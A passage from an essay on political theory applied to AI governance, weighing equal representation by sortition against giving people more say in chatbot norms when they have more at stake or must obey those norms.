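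Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to remove avoidable gaps in volunteers' chances of selection. It finds a lottery over the panels that meet the quotas, making the smallest individual chance as large as possible. If several lotteries tie, it makes the second-smallest chance as large as possible, and so on. In the example, Bob and Ella each get 1/2 and the young volunteers each get 2/3. Real pools allow far too many panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and keeps adding the panel that would most improve the lottery, until no addition helps. It then draws one panel at random from the lottery.

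The team compared the two algorithms on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. Across the ten assemblies, the smallest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of the average. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the result into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and chose one by drawing three digits in a live lottery. Volunteers could check their chances by counting the panels they were on.

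Giving volunteers unequal chances of selection may compensate for unequal rates of volunteering. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates, 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates accept, and each group gets five places. A graduate who volunteers has a 1 in 16 chance of selection, and a non-graduate who volunteers has a 1 in 4 chance. But when the invitations were sent, the average chance was 1 in 200 in both groups.

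Under LEXIMIN, volunteers can improve their chances of selection by falsely claiming to belong to a group that rarely volunteers, and nothing directly limits how large a person's chance can be. An alternative, Minimax, makes the largest chance as small as possible, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that it often leaves many people with no chance. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note that LEXIMIN's lottery contains only a few of the possible panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's. Many lotteries also produce the same individual chances, and details of the software determine which one organisers use.

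De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. The result is the same as drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but their algorithm is much faster, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Their method makes individuals' chances of selection less equal than LEXIMIN does, but leaves organisers no discretion beyond setting the quotas. The choice of quotas still matters, because an assembly with quotas for age, sex and education might include no data workers.

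### Equal among whom

Equal representation requires deciding who belongs to the population. People can't decide this by voting, because they would first have to know who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model...* quotes F. G. Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory can't itself settle disputes about boundaries. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin would include everyone whose interests a decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world.

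Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, objects that a worldwide electorate would neglect local concerns and give each person only a tiny say in any decision. She bases equal rights on membership of a shared activity, such as a state or a firm. Members treat one another as equally affected, even though particular decisions affect them somewhat differently, so they don't have to measure the effects each time. She thinks outsiders should have some input when a decision seriously threatens their basic human rights, though not always an equal vote. Gould's account is hard to apply to chatbot users, because most of them use the same product without sharing a goal.

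An AI company could sample from at least three populations. In a sample of 1,000 people, all would be American if the population is US citizens, and a little over 40 would be if it is all humanity. If the population is the product's users, the number of Americans would depend on where the company has customers, and the sample would exclude a job applicant who has never used the chatbot that screened her CV. The company would also have to decide whether someone who uses the chatbot all day counts the same as someone who opens it once a month. Sampling conversations instead of people would give heavy users more influence.

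A company could therefore choose the population that gives the answer it wants, which weakens the claim that equal representation protects the public from designers. But overrepresenting a group has the same problem, since a group can only be overrepresented relative to some population. A company can make manipulation harder by naming its population before collecting answers and by publishing results for more than one population.

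### A majority that barely cares

Suppose a proposed rule would slightly inconvenience 950 people and protect 50 others from serious danger. If everyone votes on their own interests, the rule loses by 950 to 50. It loses even if the danger is 100 times as bad for each person as the inconvenience, although rejecting it would then harm the minority more than five times as much as it benefits the majority. Critics conclude that people's power should be proportional to how much they have at stake.

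Supporters of equal representation can reply that votes are only part of a decision. According to Marmor, equality means an equal opportunity to influence others during deliberation and an equal share of power in the final decision. An assembly could spend days listening to the 50 people in danger and still count every vote once. This helps only if the majority listens and cares, and someone who compares two chatbot answers alone at a computer never hears from the minority.

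They can also reply that there is no agreed way to measure stakes. Gould warns that if influence depended on how much each decision affected a person, someone would have to decide who was affected, and someone else would have to decide who made that decision. Powerful groups could exploit the process, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate how much they were affected. This is a good reason to treat people equally when their stakes are close or disputed, but a much weaker one when one group faces danger and the other a minor inconvenience.

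### A sample that reproduces injustice

An accurate sample of an unjust society includes its prejudices in proportion. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that the main forms of injustice are domination and oppression. They argue that developers must listen to the people their systems affect in order to relate to them as equals, whether or not this improves the systems. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm divided goods. People judged the division fairer when they had this control, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. These groups may have found that they couldn't improve on it. A minority with two places on a panel of 40 could speak and still lose every vote.

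One reply is that the samples companies use now represent people less equally than an accurate sample would. OpenAI's survey, for example, excluded people who couldn't read English. Equal representation would give many excluded people more influence than they have today. It would also keep a company from deciding which injustices deserve compensation, and how much.

Supporters can also argue that extra influence in a survey is the wrong remedy for injustice. Himmelreich makes this argument about wider participation in AI generally, and Gould thinks principles of justice deal with many social harms better than democratic norms alone. A law against discrimination, for example, protects a minority without giving it extra votes. But this argument depends on courts or legislatures that can overrule an unjust result. Where no law covers what a chatbot says about a minority, members of that minority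 would have to rely on the AI company's own reviewers.

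## The case for people with more at stake

Critics of equal representation would protect such a minority by giving its members more influence over the decision itself. They start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren, 2024) traces the principle to the Roman law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all".

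The principle leaves open how large each person's say should be, and equal votes can produce results that nobody wants. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013) describes an imaginary pub that lets its customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in exchange for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of the customers badly want football, another third strongly oppose the charge, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite. Every group loses the vote it cares about most, so nobody goes to the pub. If each group had extra votes on that question, all three would be happier.

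Warren thinks that a person's claim to be included in a decision grows with its effect on their essential interests, by which he means their ability to develop their capacities and govern their own life. Missing a new film because the cinema is full gives nobody a claim. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that most voting rules satisfy anonymity, which means that it makes no difference who cast which vote. Such rules can't give more consideration to the people whom an AI system affects most.

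### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests. Interests here mean human flourishing, broadly understood, so neither having a lot of money involved nor feeling strongly automatically gives someone a large stake. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in a national election. When stakes differ, institutions often give people unequal power already. For example, a town's residents decide local questions without the rest of the country.

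Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three grounds for distributing power in proportion to people's stakes. The first is equal respect. They argue that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes are disrespectful to people who must submit to the will of others who barely care, although most people think equal respect requires equal votes. The second is autonomy. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should decide alone on matters that concern only her, and it is a natural extension to give her more power over shared matters the more they concern her. The third is that proportional power leads to better outcomes, which they support with a theorem.

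Thomas Christiano, whom Marmor cites in defence of equality, also accepts a version of the principle. Christiano (2024) argues in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* that people usually know their own interests best, have the strongest incentive to look after them, and learn from their mistakes about them. He also thinks most people have roughly equal stakes over a lifetime of decisions, so giving people more say where they have more at stake will tend to equalise their total say.

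### The theorem

Suppose a rule for a chatbot would benefit 90 people by 1 unit each and harm 10 others by 12 units each. With equal votes, the rule passes by 90 to 10, although it does 120 units of harm and only 90 units of good. If each person has one vote per unit at stake, the rule fails by 120 to 90.

The theorem generalises this result. Let I(x) and I(y) measure how well a person's interests do under options x and y, and let f be an increasing function. If each person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))| and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority will always choose the option with the larger sum of f(I) over all people. This is because the votes for x add up to the total gain in f(I) for people who do better under x, and the votes for y add up to the total loss for people who do worse, so x wins exactly when the gain is larger. Since the majority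 always prefers the option with the larger sum, it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The example used the simplest function, f(I) = I, which treats a unit of benefit the same whoever gets it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow any concave function, meaning one that rises more slowly as I grows. A unit then counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose f is the square root, and the rule takes 12 units from each of the ten and gives one unit to each of the 90. If the ten fall from 16 units to 4 and the 90 rise from 100 to 101, each of the ten has a stake of √16 − √4 = 2, each of the 90 has a stake of about 0.05, and the rule fails by 20 to 4.5. If the ten instead fall from 400 to 388 and the 90 rise from 16 to 17, the rule passes by about 11 to 3.

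To apply the theorem, someone has to measure interests on a scale that allows comparisons between people, choose f, and recalculate the weights for every pair of options. The theorem also assumes that everyone votes, and votes for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it does little harm if some people vote for the common good instead, because those votes will tend to add to the majority for the better option. It is a more serious problem if people misjudge what is good for them, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope discussion before the vote will reduce this.

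Even if a company already knew everyone's stakes, it would still have reason to ask people what they want. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake is only the size of an interest, and doesn't show which option the person would prefer. A company can know that a rule about medical advice matters greatly to people with a chronic illness without knowing whether they want the chatbot to be more cautious or less.

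A company could use such stakes either to weight people's influence or to decide whom to recruit. Suppose the ten people in the example stand for a tenth of the population, and the company can question 1,000 people. If it takes a proportional sample and counts each of the group's 100 members 12 times, the group has 57 per cent of the total influence, but the effective sample size is only about 288 by Kish's approximation. If it instead recruits 571 members and 429 other people, counts everyone once and deliberately leaves out the population weights, the group has the same share of influence and no precision is lost to unequal weights.

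### Three ways to set the weights

Philosophers who think stakes matter disagree about how to weight votes by them. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) compare three criteria and favour independent proportionality. Under this criterion, a person's weight on a decision is their share of its total effect on everyone's interests, whatever weight they have on other decisions. They argue from autonomy that the more a decision shapes someone's life, the more that person should help to make it. They would leave out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others.

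*Double Voting* (Goodin and Tanasoca, 2014) starts from the idea that voting should give everyone equal power over the world. Each person would get the same fixed amount of voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them. Someone who owns land in Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but only with fractions of a vote that add up to one. A survey could apply the same idea by giving each participant 100 points to spread over 20 proposed rules.

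Angell and Huseby object that Goodin and Tanasoca equalise votes without regard to what votes are for. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians, so Australia's border rules now affect them equally. But France is more powerful than Sweden, so equalising their power over the world means giving Albert less of a vote in Australia than Brita. Voting on chatbot rules could be unfair in a similar way. If everyone had 100 points to spread over 20 rules, someone whose disability made ten of the rules important would have ten points for each, while someone who cared about a single rule could put all 100 on it.

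The equal quantum does have the practical advantage that nobody has to measure participants' stakes, because participants decide for themselves where to use their points. It will also often give similar results to independent proportionality if Christiano is right that people's stakes are about equal over a lifetime. Similar results are less likely for a short list of chatbot rules than for all of politics, since one person could easily have a large stake in most of the list and another could have no stake in any of it.

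The third criterion is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's extra weight for people who are worse off. Angell and Huseby object that these people might vote for policies that make them poorer still, and would then get even more weight at the next vote. They also object that people disagree about what justice requires. Whoever chooses f decides how much priority the worse off deserve, instead of leaving that to the voters. This is a serious problem for an AI company, which has no mandate to impose a theory of justice, although a company that counts every unit equally is also making a choice about justice.

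Angell and Huseby mistakenly object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey must give equal stakes to two people who are equally well off, even if a decision affects one hugely and the other barely. Under the formula in the theorem, a person's stake depends on how much the decision affects them. With the square root, someone who falls from 100 units to 64 has a stake of 2, and someone who falls from 100 to 99 has a stake of 0.05. Being worse off multiplies a person's stake, so someone the decision doesn't affect still has a stake of zero.

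The two views are closer than they look. Angell and Huseby also think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, as they say in response to the worry that rich people would get more votes. So in practice they too would give extra weight to some disadvantaged people.

### Choosing groups one norm at a time

Brighouse and Fleurbaey calculate stakes separately for each pair of options, so there can be no permanent list of the people most affected by AI. Developers would have to draw up a new list for each norm, and sometimes for each choice within it.

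Suppose a company is deciding what its chatbot should do when a user writes about suicide. The chatbot could keep talking, give a helpline number and end the conversation, or alert someone else. People who are or have been suicidal have the most at stake, since the choice may affect whether they live. Their relatives and close friends also have a great deal at stake, even if they have never used a chatbot. Most other users risk only inconvenience, as when a novelist can't get help with a scene.

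The company would still have to ask the affected people what they want. Some might want the chatbot to call for help, and others might stop confiding in it if it could. Families would have a large stake in whether the chatbot may contact them, but hardly any in how it words a helpline message.

A company can't responsibly recruit people in the middle of a crisis, so it would have to rely on people who have recovered from one, who might see things differently from those still in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that when people can't represent themselves, their share of power should go to whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests. Bereaved relatives are one possibility, but they may care more about being told of a crisis, while the person in it may care more about privacy. The company should separate what relatives want for themselves from what they think the person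 would have wanted.

When AI is used to make sexual images of real people, the person depicted has the most at stake and may never have used the system. Designers call such people indirect stakeholders, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether a public AI system makes everyone a stakeholder. Anyone with a photograph online could become the subject of a fake image, but most targets are women and girls. A sample drawn from a company's users would include some targets only by chance, alongside people who want to make the images. On Angell and Huseby's view, an interest in humiliating someone should be given no weight.

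Extra votes might still not protect the person in the picture. If a million viewers each gained 0.02 units from an image and its subject lost 10,000, the viewers would win by 20,000 to 10,000. Farzulla (2026) warns in *The Axiom of Consent* that adding up many small benefits can authorise the violation of a right, and says that any right that isn't open to trade should limit the options before anyone votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach a similar conclusion by treating a right as full power over matters in which only one person has a stake. Each person would then have a veto over sexual images of themselves. A company could still consult people about harder questions, such as what counts as proof of consent or how to treat satire of politicians. Adult performers would have a large stake in some of these questions and might disagree with victims of fake images.

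Stakes are closer to equal for political content, because nearly everyone has to live under the government that results. If a chatbot nudges voters towards one party, the consequences also fall on people who have never used it. The proportionality principle itself therefore supports a roughly proportional sample of each country's residents. Some topics are exceptions. Refugees, for example, have more at stake than most citizens in how a chatbot describes asylum policy, and many of them can't vote. Candidates for office also have a lot to gain from a biased chatbot, but Christiano counts only legitimate interests, and this one probably isn't legitimate.

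On some topics, people disagree about who has more at stake. A woman who might need an abortion has a lot at stake in what a chatbot tells her about abortion. Opponents of abortion believe that the foetus has even more at stake, and that somebody should speak for it. A company couldn't weight people by their stakes without taking a side, so equal representation is safer here.

### Measuring stakes

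In the example with 100 people, the rule fails only if the ten opponents would lose more than 9 units each. A company that estimated their loss at 8 units each instead of 12 would approve the rule by 90 units to 80. Farzulla recommends repeating the calculation for every plausible set of stakes and reporting the whole range of results. If each opponent could lose anywhere from 6 to 12 units, supporters would hold between 43 and 60 per cent of the total stake, and the company would have to admit that the vote was inconclusive.

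Companies can't observe units of interest, so they would need proxies. The most obvious are the severity of a harm and a person's exposure to it, meaning how likely it is to happen to them, or how often. Exposure can begin before a product is released, as it does for data workers who review harmful material. Multiplying severity by exposure gives an expected loss, so a 1 in 100 chance of losing 1,000 units counts the same as losing ten units for certain. Farzulla points out that adding up expected gains and losses can make one person's risk of catastrophe look equivalent to many people's trivial gains, and wants researchers to publish the worst cases next to the totals. He considers money a poor proxy because it can leave out dignity, rights and irreversible harm. Christiano suggests using general interests that almost everyone shares, such as health, friendship and education, because people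 disagree about more specific ones.

Lack of exit is another sign of a large stake. In Christiano's account, what someone has at stake in an agreement depends on what will happen to them without one. A poor worker needs a particular job more than the employer needs that worker, which also gives the worker less power to bargain. Left alone, a market therefore tends to give people power in inverse proportion to their stakes. The same might happen in AI if companies listened mainly to the customers who could most easily leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that exit can replace a say in some large, anonymous settings, but it conveys little about what people want. And someone who appears in a fake image has no subscription to cancel. (The case for giving a say to everyone who is made to obey a decision also depends partly on lack of exit.)

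### The incentive to exaggerate

Asking participants how much they care would be simpler, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate. If each of the 90 supporters in the example claimed a stake of 2 instead of 1, the rule would pass by 180 to 120. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a developer can remove this incentive by recording only which answer each person prefers and fixing everyone's weight before they reply. But an almost indifferent majority can then inflict a large loss on a minority. The paper proves that with preset weights, there is no limit to how much of the achievable welfare this can waste.

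Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar weakness. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that picks a random rater for each question and does what that rater chose. How much a group stands to lose therefore hardly affects its influence. The result assumes, among other things, that users ask the same kinds of questions that the raters saw.

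When weights are based on outside facts, such as a medical history, people gain nothing by overstating their feelings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting insincerely either. But people could still lie about which group they belong to, and a large weight makes each lie more effective. If three of the 90 supporters posed as members of the affected group, each would have 12 votes, and the rule would pass by 123 to 120. Online panels contain enough impostors to make this a real danger.

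Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a way to protect people from heavy losses without weighting everyone by stake. The developer sets a floor for everyone's welfare, then maximises total welfare subject to that limit. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Suppose the ten opponents would lose 8 units each. Stake-weighted votes would pass the rule by 90 to 80, but with a floor that limits each person's loss to 5, the company could apply the rule only five eighths of the time. Increasing the ten people's weights by 12.5 per cent would make the two sides equal and result in the same compromise.

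The team tested these methods on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 participants in Community Alignment. When the researchers maximised total welfare or imitated ordinary training, some participants ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and protecting a few people accounted for most of the loss. Counting which option people preferred, but not how strongly, lost a limited amount of welfare in all four datasets, because none of them had a nearly indifferent majority opposing a minority with very strong preferences.

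That is only weak evidence that such conflicts are rare. The researchers inferred how much people cared from the choices they made, and someone who judges a trolley problem has nothing personal at stake. People who are affected without taking part, such as the subject of a fake image, don't appear in such data.

### Who draws up the list

Someone has to decide which groups are affected, and that decision can change the result. In a 2006 referendum, about 53 per cent of voters in the city of Stockholm supported a congestion charge. Commuters from outside the city would also have to pay it. Berndt Rasmussen recounts that 14 of the 25 surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, in which about 60 per cent voted no. All the votes combined were about 52.5 per cent against the charge. Opinion across the region is uncertain, because the municipalities that chose to hold a vote may have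 been the most hostile. Sweden's government made the charge permanent in 2007, reasoning that it affected the whole country.

An AI company would have similar freedom, so the result would depend heavily on the criteria it uses. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes choosing stakeholders by their power, their legitimacy and the harm they might suffer. For a medical algorithm, doctors and data scientists qualify through their power and expertise, and cancer patients qualify because mistakes could kill them. Of these reasons, only the risk to patients concerns stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let experts persuade others but would not give them extra votes. A company that selected people for their power would mostly hear from those who already have influence.

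Farzulla would identify affected people in advance, by their exposure to a decision's effects, instead of waiting for complaints. People whose harm is hidden or delayed have a stake even while they are silent. A company could publish its list of affected groups and its reasons before it collects any answers, and let outsiders propose groups it had missed. Gould's objection that someone must first decide who gets to decide would still apply, but critics would have a specific list and reasons to challenge.

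### Whether wealth buys a larger say

Goodin and Tanasoca reject proportional votes partly because people with more property have more interests at stake and so would get more votes. The same danger exists in AI, where the company that sells a chatbot may have more money at stake in its rules than any user does. Brighouse and Fleurbaey even cite shareholder votes, which are proportional to shares owned, as an example of their principle in use.

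Angell and Huseby reply that the size of an interest doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. A billionaire's loss on one investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a place central to its way of life. They concede that some rich people have more interests than some poor people, and so would still have more influence.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's concave function deals with much of the remaining problem. If the square root of wealth is a rough measure of interests, a millionaire who loses £1,000 has a stake of about 0.5, while someone who loses £100 out of £400 has a stake of about 2.7. For a whole system of agreements, Christiano proposes asking what people would have at stake regardless of the resources they happened to own. A company that measured health, safety and freedom this way would find that its profits gave it very little claim. Both solutions work only if someone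 other than the company checks the measurements.

### More influence without extra votes

Warren finds the logic of proportional votes compelling but doubts that the public would accept them. People regard an equal vote as recognition that they are moral equals, and would see unequal votes as creating different classes of citizen. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that people can still treat one another as equals when their votes are unequal, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. This argument is easier to accept for a survey about chatbots than for a national election, because nobody's citizenship depends on the survey. If the weights change with each norm, someone who counts for less on one question might also count for more on the next.

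Warren himself would keep equal votes and give affected people more influence by other means, such as consultation and protest. He notes that government agencies already use stratified samples to form citizens' panels that represent an affected public. A company could convene such a panel on suicide, for example, and publish the panel's recommendations next to the results of an ordinary survey. Readers could see where the two differed, though the company would still choose between them.

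Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and asking voters to take account of one another's stakes. Citizens would first make claims based partly on their own interests, then weigh everyone's claims by how much the decision affects each person. This avoids official measurements of stakes, but like deliberation in an assembly, it protects a minority only if the majority hears its claims and weighs them fairly.

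People can also adjust their own influence. In liquid democracy, voters may pass their vote on any issue to someone else. *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy* (Ade, Michelini and Vigiani, 2022) proves that in its model this gives more weight to people with higher stakes, while electing representatives does not. Abstention can have a similar effect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that a 40 per cent minority with high stakes will win an equal vote if enough of the majority (here, more than a third) stays at home. This can't happen when a company pays participants to judge every pair of answers, because people who don't care still have to choose. The company could let participants skip questions that don't matter to them and still pay them the same amount.

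## The case for people who must obey the rules

A decision can matter greatly to people who don't have to obey it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) takes an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and gets worse in others, so people there have a lot at stake, though nobody has ordered them to do anything. The all-affected principle would give them a say, but the all-subjected principle would not, because it reserves a say for people who have to obey the decision.

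Fung and Gray trace this second idea to Locke and Rousseau. Governments command people by force, and political rights help make those commands legitimate. But defenders of the principle disagree about what makes someone subject to a decision.

### Force, legal duty and authority

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) understands subjection as coercion. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks autonomy requires the mental capacity to make plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from other people's coercion or manipulation. A threat of punishment may leave someone with plenty of good options, but it always puts them under another person's will, just as a slave with a generous master is still not independent.

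A state that coerces people must either stop or justify the coercion to them. On the democratic view, those people must take part in the justification themselves, even if a wise ruler could have given them good reasons. Abizadeh concludes that foreigners have a claim to a say in a country's border policy, because the country uses force to keep them out.

A second version depends on legal duty. In a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Goodin and Arrhenius start from the idea that someone is subject to a law if a court could hold them answerable for breaking it, however unlikely that is. Even this test is ambiguous. For example, a Swedish law that requires drivers to wear seat belts could be read as binding only people who drive, in which case only they should vote on it. It could also be read as binding everyone in Sweden, because each of them has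 a duty to wear a seat belt if they drive.

In *The Boundaries of Democracy*, Beckman (2023) extends the principle beyond the state. He points out in his paper in Bowman's collection that a highway robber coerces people without making any rule for them, and that many rules bind people without a threat of force. He holds that people are subject to an organisation's decisions when it claims the right to tell them how to act and has enough recognition to make that claim effective. The organisation also needs procedures for making its rules and someone to settle disputes about them. States meet this test, and so can companies, scout clubs and the International Chess Federation. Etiquette fails it because nobody decides its rules.

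Beckman adds that people have a claim to a say only in organisations that ought to be democratic, and that strong enough reasons can override this claim.

### Why limit a say to people who must obey

The main argument for the principle is that self-government means living under rules you helped to make. The principle also keeps the number of participants manageable. The political scientist Robert Dahl, an early defender of it, worried that the all-affected principle might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections. Beckman adds that every additional voter makes the other votes less valuable.

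The principle may include more people than its defenders expect. Goodin observed in 2016 that many states make laws for the whole world. US law, for example, forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. If legal duty is the test, everyone should have a say in that law. In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) replies that a state can avoid this result by not making such laws, whereas it can't stop its decisions from affecting foreigners.

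Andrić has a different objection to the versions based on force and legal duty. He imagines a country called Lazyland, which adopts whatever traffic laws its neighbour Bureaucracia makes, to save work. Any speed limit Bureaucracia sets will also bind Lazylanders, so the version based on legal duty gives them a vote in Bureaucracia. If Bureaucracia's police also patrol Lazyland's roads, the version based on force gives them a vote too. Andrić thinks both results are wrong, because Bureaucracia is only governing itself and Lazylanders who dislike its laws should stop adopting them.

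Warren thinks that being affected by decisions is a better test of who should have a say than being subject to them. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, he objects that the all-subjected principle focuses on making states democratic, when even powerful states no longer control many of the things that shape their citizens' lives. He also thinks the principle is too negative, because it protects people from illegitimate rule but doesn't explain what they hope to achieve by governing themselves.

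Beckman's version answers part of the first objection, since it covers companies and international bodies as well as states. It still gives no vote to people whose weather the billionaire has ruined. Beckman says their interests may count even without a vote, and Fung and Gray mention laws that make decision-makers review the effects of their actions. Either way, these people would depend on the judgment of someone they can't remove from power.

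The all-subjected and all-affected principles may also be less opposed than they look, because having to obey a decision is one way of being affected by it. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, since they think the all-subjected principle must be supplemented by the other anyway.

### Whether a chatbot's norms bind anyone

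A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec contains instructions for a model. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user has broken no rule and has no duty to do anything. Terms of use do set rules for users, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. Much of what chatbots do is tell people what is true, and Beckman lists authority over what to believe among the things the principle doesn't seem to cover.

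Most behaviour norms therefore don't subject anyone by themselves, but they can become part of how one person rules another when an employer or a government makes people deal with the model. The table compares five people under the three versions of subjection and under the all-affected principle.

| Person | Coerced? | Under a legal duty? | Under a claim of authority? | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
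| Voluntary chatbot user | No | Terms of use only | Terms of use only | Usually a little |
| Worker whose employer requires the tool | By the employer | To the employer | The employer's | Depends on the task |
| Benefits claimant whom a state system assesses | By the state | To the state | The state's | Heavily |
| User with no practical alternative | Arguably, by the developer | Terms of use only | Terms of use only | Often heavily |
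| Non-user whom an output describes | No | No | No | Sometimes heavily |

Voluntary users have the weakest claim to count as subject to an AI's rules. Goodin and Arrhenius mention a nuisance-law doctrine that denies compensation to someone who builds a house beside a factory already emitting fumes. Similarly, someone who signs up for a chatbot with published rules could have avoided them. A person who has relied on the chatbot for years has a better complaint when its rules change.

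Abizadeh's reasoning suggests that voluntary users have some claim to a say in norms about persuasion, although they are not strictly subjects. Raz counts manipulation as well as coercion as a loss of independence, so a chatbot that manipulated its users would wrong them in a similar way to coercion, even if they were free to leave.

The worker is in a position like the Lazylanders'. The employer has adopted a tool whose norms somebody else wrote, and the developer doesn't claim to govern the employer's staff. On Andrić's reasoning, the worker should have a say in the employer's decision to use the tool, but none in how the developer designs it. However, the Lazylanders adopted the foreign laws themselves and could repeal them, whereas the worker may have had no vote on the tool. A say at work also helps only with settings the employer can change, and only the developer can change a hard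 rule.

A benefits claimant counts as subject to the rules on every version of the argument. She must give the state accurate information, and the state can stop her payments or prosecute her if she doesn't. Even if the government bought the AI system from a company, officials decided to use it, so her claim is mainly to a say in which system the government chooses and what rules it sets. The company would be wise to consult claimants too, because it may have written norms that officials never examined, such as how the model treats an incomplete answer.

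The three versions give different answers about a person with no practical alternative, such as someone whose only bank handles every complaint through one chatbot. On Beckman's account, she is subject only to the terms of use, because nobody otherwise claims a right to her obedience. She may count as coerced if the developer's rule deliberately closes off an option that she can't find elsewhere, as in Steingrüber and Baum's example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. On Abizadeh's account, this depends on whether somebody is imposing their will on her. Nobody is ruling her if the chatbot just can't understand her complaint. The all-affected principle includes her whether the chatbot is following a deliberate rule or failing to understand her.

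Finally, suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a fraud conviction. The applicant may lose the job, but he has no account and no duty to the developer, so no version of the all-subjected principle gives him a say in the chatbot's norms about real people. He is subject to his country's defamation law and can vote on that, but this is little help if the developer is abroad or if he never learns why the employer rejected him.

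The principles also give different results for a worker who must use an AI tool to file travel expenses. This worker is a subject, but may have almost nothing at stake in how the tool behaves. A developer that surveyed only subjects would include the worker and leave out the applicant.

### Employees and outsiders

*The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (Chan, 2026) uses the all-subjected principle to argue that AI companies may consult outsiders but have good reason to reserve equal power for their employees. Chan, a political theorist at Cambridge, assesses four grounds for including people in decisions about AI: its effects on them, solidarity, subjection, and whether including them would do any good. AI affects outsiders, but Chan thinks this earns them only a modest say. Employees also share a culture and interests, and have to obey senior managers or risk their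 careers. Chan doesn't see why the benefits of hearing from outsiders would depend on giving them equal power.

Chan concludes that calls to democratise AI face a dilemma. If they mean only that outsiders should have some say, they ask for little more than companies already do when they invite the public to test a product. If they mean that outsiders should have the same power as employees, they need a much stronger justification. (Chan thinks the more serious problem is that employees who raise ethical concerns have too little power, and favours workplace democracy.)

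The argument from subjection supports a narrower conclusion than Chan draws. Employees have to obey their managers at work, so they have a claim to some say in how the company treats them. But a rule about how the chatbot discusses suicide doesn't bind the company's accountants any more than it binds people outside the company. Engineers who must train the model to follow the rule have a better claim, since they could lose their jobs for refusing. Contractors who must follow the company's labelling guidelines have a similar claim, although they may not count as employees.

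Some outsiders are subjects too. Chan gives the example of a government that makes citizens record their health in an AI tool every week during a pandemic, and may prosecute those who don't. Chan agrees that the all-subjected principle supports wider participation in decisions about such a tool. The same reasoning applies to benefits claimants and workers at other companies who have to use an AI system, though their claims are mainly against the government or employer that requires it. The case for giving outsiders only a modest say is therefore much stronger for products that people use by choice.

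Solidarity is also a doubtful reason to prefer employees. Chan suggests that people without a shared identity are more likely to decide out of self-interest, but a shared culture can also lead a whole workforce to make the same mistake. Chan concedes that a democratic company might unanimously support unethical practices, which would then look more legitimate, so Chan also wants democratic states to have more control over technology companies. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that companies can improve accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

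A company has many options between giving people a modest say and giving them equal power. If people have no choice about using a system, the company could give them most of the places in a consultation on the norms for that use. It could also publish their answers separately and promise to explain any decision that went against them. They would then have real influence over those norms, but less power than employees over how the company is run.

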